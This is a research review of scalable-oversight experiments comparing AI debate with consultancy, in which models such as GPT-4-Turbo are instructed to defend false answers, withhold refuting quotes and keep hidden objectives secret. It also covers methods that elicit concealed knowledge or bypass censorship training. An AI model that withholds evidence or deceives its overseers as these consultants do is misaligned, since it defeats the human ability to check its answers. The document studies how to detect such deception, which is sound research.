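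Other tips were for handling the model as a chatbot that needed firm instructions. Judges could ask for bulleted lists to get more information into each reply, or threaten to vote against the model unless it replied only with quotes. If they still learned little, they could stop early and report low confidence to avoid the penalty for further rounds.

GPT-4 could be clumsy. In its debate on *The Cool War*, the dishonest debater itself quoted the report about the invoice in the stolen car and claimed that it showed Pashkov making trouble for the Americans. The dishonest human consultant had left this passage out.

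Even after a consultant gives away the correct answer, further questions can give it a chance to change the judge's mind. In one of the random transcripts, the judge had to decide why the man in *The Spy in the Elevator* never leaves his apartment building. The correct answer is that he fears radiation, but GPT-4 had to argue that he is locked in. When the judge asked for a summary, the model wrote that fear of radiation after a war had isolated the building. The judge put 99% on the correct answer but continued to ask questions. The model kept insisting that radiation was only the background and that a broken elevator was the immediate cause, and the judge ended up 80% sure of the wrong answer.

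The researchers told GPT-4 to argue persuasively for its answer and never concede. Their instructions didn't cover requests for a neutral summary or tell the model to keep particular facts secret. The tricks may have worked as much because of these omissions as because of any general inability to deceive.

### Questioning models that withhold facts

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that simple questioning can fail completely when a model has been told to conceal something. They don't use the judge-and-consultant design or the strongest models of late 2026, but they test more directly whether questions can bring out a hidden fact.

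In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks together with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. They then asked it four fixed questions, first a multiple-choice question about whether it had a secret objective, then open questions. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as disclosed if it came up in at least half of ten repetitions; by that measure, GPT-4.1 disclosed none of them.

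The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 770 short examples. In each one, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. After this training, the same four questions that had got nothing out of the original model drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model denied or refused more often when the researchers dropped the multiple-choice question and asked more openly about the secret objective. Good questions therefore helped once training had made the model more likely to admit things.

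Some models withhold facts because of how their developers trained them, without any instruction from an experimenter. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. The researchers asked 90 questions ten times each, and counted a fact as disclosed if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller of two Qwen3 models disclosed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it disclosed 73%.

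The researchers call this repeated asking "interrogation", but it involves no follow-up questions. In a separate test, they tried one follow-up, asking the model whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. This was useful with the larger Qwen3 model, although it produced more false alarms than the best method. The smaller model's confessions were more common after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so a judge who trusted them would have been worse off.

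Showing the model its own response as if another model had written it, and asking whether it was accurate, worked better. The results were nearly as good as those from an uncensored model. A judge could try something similar by giving a consultant's argument to a second copy of the same model. In a hidden-passage task, that copy would also need the story, so the judge would more or less be bringing back the second expert that questioning was supposed to replace.

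Two other methods also worked on larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen. One filled the conversation with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before asking about a censored subject. The other had the model continue a document in which an "unbiased AI" replies. Both seem to bypass the censorship training rather than catch the model in a contradiction. No technique removed every falsehood. Both methods also require control over what the model sees, and a judge doesn't have that control over a human consultant.

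A persistent judge might still do better. Li and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, and Casademunt and colleagues mostly repeated the same one. In the simplest test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an AI auditor sees only one prompt and response before guessing the word that a model is hiding. The judge of *Muck Man* succeeded by noticing what was missing from one reply and asking for it in the next question, which these tests don't attempt.

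Some evidence also suggests that models conceal more from a listener who doesn't already know the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulated trading scenario in which a model acts on an inside tip and then has to say whether it received non-public information. When the manager receiving the report didn't know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for a Gemma model and 13 points higher for a Qwen model. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. This gives some support to the participants' advice to change how one asks. It is less encouraging for the hidden-passage task, where the judge never knows the truth beforehand.

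## The 2024 study that varied who asked the questions

The participants at New York University had a lot of advice on how to question a consultant, but nobody had compared different questioners. Khan and colleagues did so by having the human judge question some consultants and an AI model question others. If questions help because judges can ask about their own doubts, judges should be more accurate when they ask the questions themselves.

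Khan and colleagues presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They kept the hidden-passage task but used AI models as the experts, which let them collect 953 human judgements in the main test, more than twice the number of sessions in the 2023 study.

### The four conditions

| Condition | Experts | Who asks questions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two | Nobody | Human judge |
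| Interactive debate | Two | Human judge | The same human judge |
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judge |
| Interactive consultancy | One | Human judge | The same human judge |

Every session had three rounds, so the questioner could ask questions twice. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so the experts could write at most 900 words per session in all four conditions.

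Both kinds of consultancy include questions, so the study allows a comparison between asking questions and asking none only in the debates, which always include an opponent.

GPT-4-Turbo was a fairly basic questioner. Khan and colleagues suggested that it ask about whatever seemed most suspicious, press on weak reasoning and point out unverified quotes. They didn't suggest the more specific tactics from the 2023 study, such as asking for the text around a quote or making the best case for the other answer.

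### Consultants selected for persuasiveness

The experts were also GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments. Another copy, which couldn't see the story, estimated how strongly each argument would push it towards the consultant's answer, and the judge saw only the highest-rated one.

Before each argument, the consultant wrote private notes restating its position, reminding itself not to concede, and planning the answer to the judge's question that would best serve its side. It was also instructed to choose quotes that supported its answer more than the other one, and to remember that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". This comes close to an explicit instruction to omit evidence selectively.

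Honest consultants got the same instructions. They too had reason to leave out awkward passages, so a judge could not treat one-sided quoting as a sign of dishonesty.

This consultant was a much tougher opponent than the GPT-4 consultant of 2023, which deceived its judges in only 13% of the sessions where it was dishonest. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a false answer tend to concede even when told not to, so they repeatedly revised the instructions to prevent this. They evaluated each revision by how often the consultant won, because a consultant that concedes when it is wrong makes judges look more accurate than they are.

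### The judges

The researchers hired 30 people through an annotation company at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions about magazine articles. They kept the 21 whose answers agreed most with the others' and who gave good explanations. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because a real supervisor of a more capable system wouldn't have the correct answers.

Each judge worked through the same 47 test questions over four weeks and saw each question in only one condition. The researchers rotated the conditions so that every judge did about the same number of sessions in each. This avoids a weakness of the 2023 study, in which some judges did mostly debates and others mostly consultancies.

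Judges did not learn the correct answers during the test. This prevented practice from distorting the comparison, but it also meant that judges never found out when a consultant had deceived them, so they had no reason to change their questions. The 2023 participants developed most of their tactics by studying such mistakes. The 2024 judges may therefore have been less skilled questioners, although they had judged many sessions in the trial runs before the main test.

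### Accuracy

Judges were about 78% accurate in consultancy and 88% in debate. Debate did better in both the static setting (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). The gap is almost the same size as in 2023, but the evidence for it is stronger because there are more judgements and the judges spent equal time on each procedure. Debate also beat consultancy in every trial run that included both, although the researchers changed the instructions, the length of the arguments and how they selected them between runs.

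Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between static and interactive consultancy, but this is limited evidence that the two are equal. With roughly 240 judgements in each condition, a difference would have to exceed about seven percentage points to reach significance. The study could therefore have missed a benefit of several points from letting judges ask their own questions, which would be a good part of debate's ten-point lead.

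The p-values suggest there may have been a small benefit. The two kinds of debate were equally accurate and the conditions were about the same size, so the weaker result in the interactive setting suggests that consultancy was a little closer to debate there, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Even if the two consultancies had produced exactly equal results, GPT-4-Turbo might have asked the same questions as a person, or people might have asked better questions without getting more information from the consultant. Khan and colleagues observed that human judges tended to ask more pointed questions and reach the weak parts of an argument sooner. This favours the second explanation, but they describe the observation as anecdotal.

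The limit of two questions also matters because it meant a judge in the 2024 study had to decide after three turns from the consultant. In the 2023 study, the judge of *Muck Man* was still leaning towards the wrong answer after five turns.

Human judges were equally accurate in debates with questions and in static debates, which had none. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. It also seems to conflict with the New York University pilots, where debates without questions left judges confused and often ended too early. But the 2024 debates always ran for three rounds, and the debaters were told to explain the background first, then attack the opponent's argument, then answer the opponent's criticism. This structure may have served much the same purpose as the judges' questions in New York. An opponent may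 also ask the useful questions anyway, in which case we can infer little from the result about a lone consultant.

The judges' confidence was also more informative in debate. If a supervisor discards the static debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remain, and the judges are 94% accurate on them. At every confidence threshold the researchers tested, the remaining judgements were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

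### Why judges made mistakes

Judges chose the wrong answer 161 times. The researchers read each of these transcripts along with the relevant parts of the story, and recorded one or more causes. The most common were:

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge agreed with a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
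| Honest expert chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence in it | 11% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotes could not easily show the correct answer | 5% | 26% |

Missing evidence was thus an even more common cause than in the 2023 study, where it contributed to 52% of the mistaken consultancies. Excessive trust was a much smaller problem. Most of the deceived judges had seen real quotes that partly supported the false answer, and the consultant had withheld the quotes that would have refuted it.

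The main cause of mistakes in debate seems easier to fix. An honest debater who overlooks the best quote would do better with more skill, and Khan and colleagues consider the debaters the main limit on accuracy. But more skill in a dishonest consultant lowers accuracy, because the consultant is less likely to reveal damaging evidence by accident.

The 74% figure combines static and interactive consultancies. Human judges couldn't extract anything in the static ones, so the figure doesn't show whether people extracted more evidence than GPT-4-Turbo did. The label also depends on hindsight, because the researchers knew which passage would have settled the question. A judge's failure to obtain that passage doesn't mean a better question would have produced it.

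The table also lets us estimate how often dishonest consultants succeeded. Judges were wrong in 22% of roughly 475 consultancies, or about 105 times. At least 74% of these mistakes involved a dishonest consultant, and at least 13% involved an honest one who quoted badly. If half the consultants were dishonest, judges accepted 33% to 38% of false answers and rejected 6% to 11% of true ones. Human consultants in 2023 deceived their judges 40% of the time, so a selected GPT-4-Turbo consultant was about as good at defending a false answer as a university debater.

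### Absent or hidden

Khan and colleagues attribute these failures to the fact that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the story contains none or the consultant is hiding it.

A static consultancy about an organisation called the CPA shows how this affects an honest consultant. The question was how the CPA prevents crime. The consultant correctly argued for surveillance, public shaming and psychological treatments, including lobotomy, and the wrong answer was brain implants. GPT-4-Turbo asked for evidence that would confirm or rule out implants, and then for something that would rule them out conclusively. The consultant could only repeat a list of treatments that doesn't mention implants but ends with "a dozen other methods". The human judge still chose the correct answer with 95% confidence because the quotes supported it so well. But the two questions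 had added little, and a dishonest consultant with equally impressive quotes could have answered them the same way.

The judge's questions worked better in an interactive consultancy about why Conners is upset with his subordinate, Bridges. The correct answer is that Conners has received a report of Bridges's unprofessional behaviour, but the dishonest consultant claimed that a senator had reprimanded Conners over it. When the judge asked for a passage that mentions a senator, the consultant quoted a line about Bridges getting a senator's secretary drunk. The judge then asked whether the story contains any confrontation with the senator or whether the consultant was inferring one. The consultant admitted that the text has no such scene, and the judge assigned a probability of 85% to the correct answer.

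A third judge asked sensible questions but still chose the wrong answer. The judge had to decide why nobody in town knows Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant argued that he is a local visitor using a false name. The judge immediately thought of the correct explanation and asked whether Gorka could be using an alias because he is an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that nothing suggests the townspeople know of any such visitor, which doesn't answer the question. The judge then asked whether Gorka might be the man's real name, and the consultant repeated that the post office and the police had never heard of him. The consultant never quoted a line about having travelled between habitable star systems for centuries. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer was 55%, the lowest the system allowed.

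In the Conners session, the consultant's answer required a particular scene, so the judge knew what to ask for and could count its absence against the consultant. In the Gorka session, the answer fitted everything the consultant had quoted. The judge lacked evidence for the other answer, and the consultant could omit that evidence without leaving a visible gap in its own case. Questioning is therefore more promising when a false answer makes specific claims that the story doesn't support than when it is merely a poorer reading of selected facts.

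### Differences between judges

Judges' performance varied far more against dishonest consultants than against honest ones or in debates. This might mean that some people are much better questioners than others, and that selecting or training judges would improve consultancy.

Much of the variation may be due to chance, though, because each judge met only about 12 dishonest consultants in the main test. Even if every judge had the same 65% chance of catching each one, their scores would typically differ from 65% by around 14 percentage points. Chance would produce less variation in debate, where each judge had about twice as many sessions and a higher success rate. Identifying the skilled questioners would take many more sessions per person.

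Khan and colleagues also combined several judges' answers to the same question, which raised accuracy by up to 10% in all conditions. Combining answers averages out careless mistakes. In consultancy, it also usually brought together judges who had heard opposing cases, because the researchers randomised the consultant's side for each judge. As a group, these judges had something closer to the information in a debate, although no expert had replied to another. Debate was still more accurate than consultancy.

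Taking several votes from an AI judge on the same consultancy transcript slightly reduced accuracy. Repeated judgments of one side's evidence apparently do not replace hearing the other side, although the comparison is loose because one experiment used people and the other used a model.

### More rounds of questions

AI judges became more accurate over up to six rounds of consultancy, which is the most encouraging result for questioning. In debates on the same 400 questions, the AI judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate after that, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse.

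Honest and dishonest consultants both lost persuasiveness, but the dishonest ones must have lost more, because accuracy rose. The questions may have exposed falsehoods, but judges could also have produced this pattern by becoming more suspicious of everyone.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, shows how. Suppose that each consultancy leaves the judge with an impression of how strong the case is. Honest consultants make a slightly better impression on average, the impressions of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the judge accepts any answer whose case clears a certain bar. Take a very trusting judge who accepts 98% of true answers and 90% of false ones:

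accuracy = ½ × 98% + ½ × (100% − 90%) = 54%

AI judges also reached 54% accuracy with consultants in the main comparison, although the two acceptance rates are invented for this example. Suppose the judge becomes harder to convince without learning anything new. Its acceptance rate falls to 90% for true answers and about 70% for false ones, so its accuracy rises to 60%. The judge gains six points just by being more suspicious, because more of the dishonest consultants had only barely convinced it before.

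Khan and colleagues suggest that repeated questions made the AI judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. A transcript full of sceptical questions might have that effect even if none of the answers revealed anything. The study had no control to test this, such as replacing the questions with neutral requests to continue or warning the judge at the start that the consultant may be lying. If accuracy rose as much with such a control as it did with real questions, the improvement would not depend on the content of the questions.

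Human judges have less to gain from general suspicion because they are already far more sceptical. On the estimates above, they accepted roughly a third of false answers and about nine in ten true ones. In the same model, using the best possible threshold for accepting an answer would raise their accuracy from 78% to between 80% and 82%, still well below the 88% they reached in debate. Questions would have to bring out information that separates honest consultants from dishonest ones to close the rest of the gap.

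The AI results date from January 2024 and are a poor guide to how well current models could judge. Later experiments also give reason not to treat human and AI judges as interchangeable. Carro, Mester and colleagues concluded in 2026 that debate helps people correct their judgements but does not do the same for weaker AI models. Follow-up questions may not help a judge discriminate either. Casademunt and colleagues tried one that was useful with the larger Qwen3 model but misleading with the smaller one.

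## Tests in which the judge knows or can see part of the evidence

Dishonest consultants in the hidden-passage experiments won mainly by leaving things out, which they could do because only they had read the story. A judge who can see the whole problem, or already knows something about the subject, should be harder to deceive. Such a judge might also ask better questions, since noticing an odd answer takes some knowledge.

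But a judge who knows something also has more to lose. If a judge gets 80% of the questions right alone, an honest consultant can add at most 20 points, while a dishonest one can take away as many as 80. With equal numbers of each:

change in accuracy = ½ × (rise with honest consultants) − ½ × (fall with dishonest consultants)

Suppose a judge who has part of the evidence is right 80% of the time without a consultant, 95% with an honest one, and 55% with a dishonest one. If half the consultants are honest, the judge's average accuracy with a consultant is 75%, five points lower than without one. A judge who has none of the evidence and starts at 50% would gain 25 points by reaching the same 95% and 55%. Consultants can therefore look useful in experiments that hide the passage and harmful in those where the judge has part of the evidence, even if judges handle the arguments equally well in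 both.

### Nine tasks with AI judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the judge could question the consultant but not the debaters. The Google DeepMind researchers left questions out of the debates because Khan and colleagues had found that questions made no difference in debate. The study therefore directly compares questioning an advocate with having an opponent, whereas the debates in the 2023 study had both.

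The experiment dates from 2024, and its models are now far behind the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and the debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. A consultancy had three rounds, so the judge could ask two questions before deciding. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, and ran each consultancy twice, once with an honest consultant and once with a dishonest one.

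| Tasks | What the judge sees | Debate or questioned consultancy? | Debate or answering alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage (three datasets) | The question, the two answers and whatever the experts quote | Debate more accurate | Debate more accurate, except with Gemma 7B |
| Mathematics and code, logic, science and general knowledge (five datasets) | The whole problem | Debate more accurate | Debate better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
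| Questions with images (one dataset, judged only by Gemini 1.5 Pro) | The whole problem, including the image | Debate more accurate | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

The result for images is the least certain. According to the main text, consultancy was significantly worse on the image task, but according to the appendix, this was the one task where the difference was not significant.

Debate beat questioned consultancy even where the judge could see everything the experts saw, so hidden evidence can't be the only reason an opponent helps. The extra text in a debate is also an unlikely explanation. Consultants and debaters had the same limit of 150 words per turn, so a debate could contain twice as much argument. But accuracy didn't change significantly when the researchers cut both procedures from three rounds to one, and a one-round debate contains at most 300 words, fewer than the 450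 allowed in a full consultancy.

The same test is one of the few to compare a questioned consultant with an unquestioned one. With a single round, the judge decides after the opening argument, without asking any questions. Adding two questions and two more turns of argument made no detectable difference to these judges. This result conflicts with that of Khan and colleagues, who found that AI judges improved over up to six rounds of consultancy. Neither experiment separates the effect of the questions from that of the extra argument.

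The last column of the table shows that Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone than after a debate on the problems they could see. Consultancy was less accurate than debate on these problems, which implies that both judges would also have done better without a consultant. Even on the hidden-passage tasks, every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself instead of relying on an expert's account.

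Questions can still work when the judge has some background knowledge. In one published session, a dishonest consultant claimed that an AI had first beaten a professional at Go in 1996. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, knew of AlphaGo's victory and asked for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant responded with a vaguer claim about a program called Handtalk in the 1990s. The judge asked why it was avoiding the request, got another evasive reply and chose the correct answer, 2016.

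A bolder consultant could have invented a player. These tasks had no source text, so the judge had no verified quotes to rely on. A consultant can't hide part of a problem that the judge sees in full, but a judge who can't check facts or follow the reasoning may be no better off.

The researchers found further support for this when they read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the mistake was an error of logic by the judge. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use that information.

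### When the consultant argues for its own answer

To test open consultancy, the DeepMind researchers reused sessions in which the judge could ask questions, keeping only those where the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly.

The consultant's preferred answer was correct for 88% of the hidden-passage questions, 84% of the visible text problems and 71% of the image problems. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would get those scores, and the actual judges came close to doing so. They rejected wrong answers much more often when an opponent argued against those answers.

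Average accuracy can hide this weakness. On the hidden-passage tasks, open consultancy was more accurate overall than open debate, because the consultant was usually right and an opponent sometimes talked the judge out of a correct answer. Someone who only wants good advice now might therefore prefer consultancy, but using the judge's verdicts to train the consultant would reward most of its mistakes.

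*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) studies that second use with newer models. The researchers left out questions from the judge in the main experiments for simplicity, after finding that they had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B. This is more direct evidence about questions than the DeepMind comparison of one round with three, although it comes from a preliminary test of one model.

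The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution and defended it, and a weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic also gave its own verdict on the solution, with reasons. Neither the strong model nor the critic had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two verdicts, they calculated

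F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and then averaged the two results. Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall is the share of the solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

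Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or a place where a puzzle solution broke its own rule, and the judge could check the objection against the problem.

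Both studies of visible problems found that judges approve answers too often when they hear only one side, but the consultants had different reasons for being wrong. A consultant who has to defend a false answer may know what is wrong with it and keep quiet. One who chose the answer may not know it's wrong, and then no question can draw out the error. An independent critic can still find the error because it examines the solution afresh.

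The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. One critique was enough, since removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

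People have done better with a lone assistant that had no side to defend. Bowman, Hyun, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let participants question an unreliable AI assistant freely in a chat. The participants answered exam questions and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. They did substantially better than they had unaided, and better than the assistant did alone.

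The second comparison is more interesting because a person who always accepts the assistant's answer scores the same as the assistant. To score higher, the participants must have rejected some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. They could combine what it said with what they knew.

The DeepMind researchers describe this as similar to open consultancy, and it is the most encouraging result for a person questioning a single AI system. But the assistant wasn't trying to win, so it could volunteer a fact that counted against its own answer or change its mind when a question revealed a problem. A dishonest consultant has to avoid both. The benefit also includes whatever people gained from seeing the assistant's answer, so it can't all be credited to their questions.

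### People judging claims about COVID-19

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* could question both the consultant and the debaters. The 68 judges were recruited through an online platform, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds of consultancy or debate, and then answered again. The 121 claims came from a dataset checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the consultant and the debaters and had reference sources to cite.

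These judges already knew something about the subject because they had lived through the pandemic. Over 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before hearing any argument to 70.1% afterward. Over 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The flat result for consultancy conceals a lot of movement:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
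| Right | Honest | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Dishonest | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Honest | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Dishonest | 90 | 18.9% |

Across all rows combined, honest consultants raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and dishonest ones lowered it from 61% to 37%. In total, 79 judgments changed from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong, a net loss of six. The study reports p < 0.01 for the decline, but a split of 79 to 85 could easily arise by chance.

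Judges accepted the dishonest consultant's answer in 63% of the sessions, compared with at most about 40% in the hidden-passage studies with people. The rate was higher partly because many of the COVID-19 judges already believed the false answer. But dishonest consultants also changed the minds of about half the judges who started with the right answer.

Judges who were less than 40% confident in a correct first answer abandoned it in 41% of consultancies, compared with 27% for those who were at least 70% confident. But the confident judges also corrected wrong answers less often, at 42% compared with 54% for the less confident. They seem to have been more stubborn in general and only modestly better at telling good advice from bad.

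In consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for the mainstream judges, but less than five points higher for the sceptics, which was not statistically significant.

Judges' confidence was also unreliable in consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy, so in consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

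### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues define consultancy as an exchange in which the judge asks questions. They ran their sessions on a chat platform, but they don't describe the questioning in detail in their account of the human experiment. In the debates, people only read a finished transcript. As in the DeepMind study, the consultancy includes questions from the judge, while the debate includes an opponent instead.

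In this study, published in October 2026, each participant chose between two statements on one of ten subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, black holes or mirror-image molecules. One choice was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only researched them and lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words. There was no hidden text, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up.

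Of the 80 people in the consultancy group, 41 answered correctly beforehand and 39 afterwards (51.25% and 48.75%, p = 1.0), while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and average confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%.

In consultancy, people who changed their minds were about as likely to make a mistake as to correct one. Of the 39 who started with the wrong answer, 16 switched to the right one, and of the 41 who started with the right answer, 18 gave it up. In debate, 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer gave it up.

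The samples are small, though, and the debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Final accuracy differed by about nine points, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to 24. The researchers also wrote the statements without having specialists check them. The result fits the COVID-19 study, but would be weak evidence by itself.

AI judges started with much more knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 was 84% accurate before consultancy and 77% accurate afterwards (p = 0.041), switching from right to wrong on 22 questions and from wrong to right on 7. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% when the researchers instructed it to hold a true general belief about the subject, and raised it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. In all three cases accuracy moved towards 50%, as one would expect if the judge tends to defer to whichever side is speaking.

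### What accounts for the different results

None of these studies changed only how much the judge could see. The DeepMind researchers came closest by using two versions of the same set of graduate-level science questions. In one, the experts also had a specialist's explanation of the correct answer, which the judge couldn't read. But the judge saw the same question both times, so the versions differed in what the experts knew.

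The loss compared with answering alone is the effect most plausibly due to the judge's own knowledge. In Khan and colleagues' tests, judges got 60% right without an expert and about 78% with a consultant. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 84%, so it had much less to gain. A better-informed judge may still answer more questions correctly than a blind one, but the consultant is less likely to be the reason.

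People in the October study began at 51% and gained nothing, which starting knowledge doesn't explain. The task probably matters more. Consultants in the hidden-passage experiments could support their claims with verified quotes, which made an AI judge more accurate in Khan and colleagues' tests. Participants in the October study had only the consultant's unverified claims. They also had less practice, since each judged a single session.

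The effect of the judge is easier to isolate, because Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several AI models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both began at about 85%, but after reading the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%. The task and arguments were the same, so the difference must come from the judge. This is also a reason not to assume that the DeepMind results would hold for people, because they come entirely from AI judges.

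The absence of questions from judges explains little of debate's advantage over consultancy. In the DeepMind and October studies, only the consultancy judges were supposed to be able to ask questions, and debate still did better. The May 2026 study did not allow questions, but its preliminary runs suggest that allowing them would have made little difference for AI judges. The effect on human judges is still unknown, because neither study that used them included a group that heard the consultant but could not reply.

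## Questioning in police interviews and courts

Psychologists who study lying have compared people who question a suspect with people who only watch, which is close to the comparison missing from the consultancy experiments. In one study in Hartwig (2005), *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, 30 police officers with an average of almost 22 years' service each questioned a student who might have taken part in a staged drug deal. The officers could ask whatever they liked. Each also watched a video of a colleague's interview. They correctly judged whether the student was lying in 56.7% of cases, both when they asked the questions and when they watched.

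With only 30 judgements of each kind, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 74%, so the officers may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect. But in earlier experiments, students who watched the questioning also did at least as well as those who asked the questions, although the questioners had to follow a script. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that human judges did not do significantly better with their own questions than with an AI model's.

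Hartwig suggests that experience seems to help so little because officers rarely find out whether they were right. A customs officer, for example, learns nothing about the travellers he decides not to search. Lack of feedback can't fully explain why judges are deceived in consultancy, because judges in the 2023 study were told after every session whether they were right, and dishonest consultants still often deceived them.

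Another reason is that liars give themselves away less than people think. A 2003 review of 158 possible signs of lying, summarised by Hartwig, found that few were linked to deception, and only weakly. Liars tend to have higher voices and wider pupils, but a judge reading a consultant's text can't observe either sign.

### Holding back the evidence

Police officers usually have evidence from another source, which the judge of a consultancy lacks. The strategic use of evidence is an interview technique that relies on such evidence. Suppose that a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of a crime. The interviewer first asks the suspect for a free account of the day, without mentioning the sighting. The interviewer then asks specifically whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove. The interviewer reveals the sighting only at the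 end.

A guilty suspect has to decide what to admit without knowing what the interviewer knows. Admitting to being near the scene is risky, but so is denying it, since the interviewer may have proof that he was there. In Hartwig's experiments, liars tended to leave such details out when giving their account in their own words, and then deny them when asked directly. Innocent suspects mostly mentioned them, since they saw no reason not to.

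Many police interviews instead begin with the officer presenting the evidence, and some manuals recommend this. A guilty suspect who hears about the car at the start can invent a harmless reason for driving there.

Hartwig tested whether it matters when interviewers reveal their evidence. Students either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or ran an innocent errand that required them to touch the same briefcase, so the witness reports and fingerprints fit both groups and could not prove guilt by themselves. Other students watched videos of the interviews and judged whether the suspects were lying. They were right about 61% of the time when the interviewer revealed the evidence at the end, but only about 42% of the time when it was revealed at the start. Liars who knew about the evidence from the start contradicted it as rarely as innocent suspects did.

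The best-known result comes from a training experiment that Hartwig and three colleagues published in 2006. They recruited 82 police trainees and gave half of them about three hours of training. This half learned to find the incriminating details in a case file and plan questions around them, and they practised on each other. All 82 then read a short case file and interviewed one mock suspect each. The untrained half had similar information but could conduct the interview however they wanted.

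| | Untrained interviewers | Trained interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Liars judged to be lying | 55% | 86% |
| Truth tellers judged to be truthful | 57% | 85% |
| All correct judgements | 56.1% | 85.4% |

The trained interviewers also believed more of the truth tellers, so training hadn't merely made them more suspicious. Their questioning led liars, but not truth tellers, to contradict the evidence more often. They also used these contradictions to decide whom to believe, which the untrained interviewers didn't do. The untrained interviewers had the case file too but did little better than guess, so having the evidence was not enough.

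With only 41 interviewers in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from 11 to 48 percentage points. The suspects were volunteers with little to lose, and the evidence against them was always accurate, whereas evidence in real investigations is sometimes wrong.

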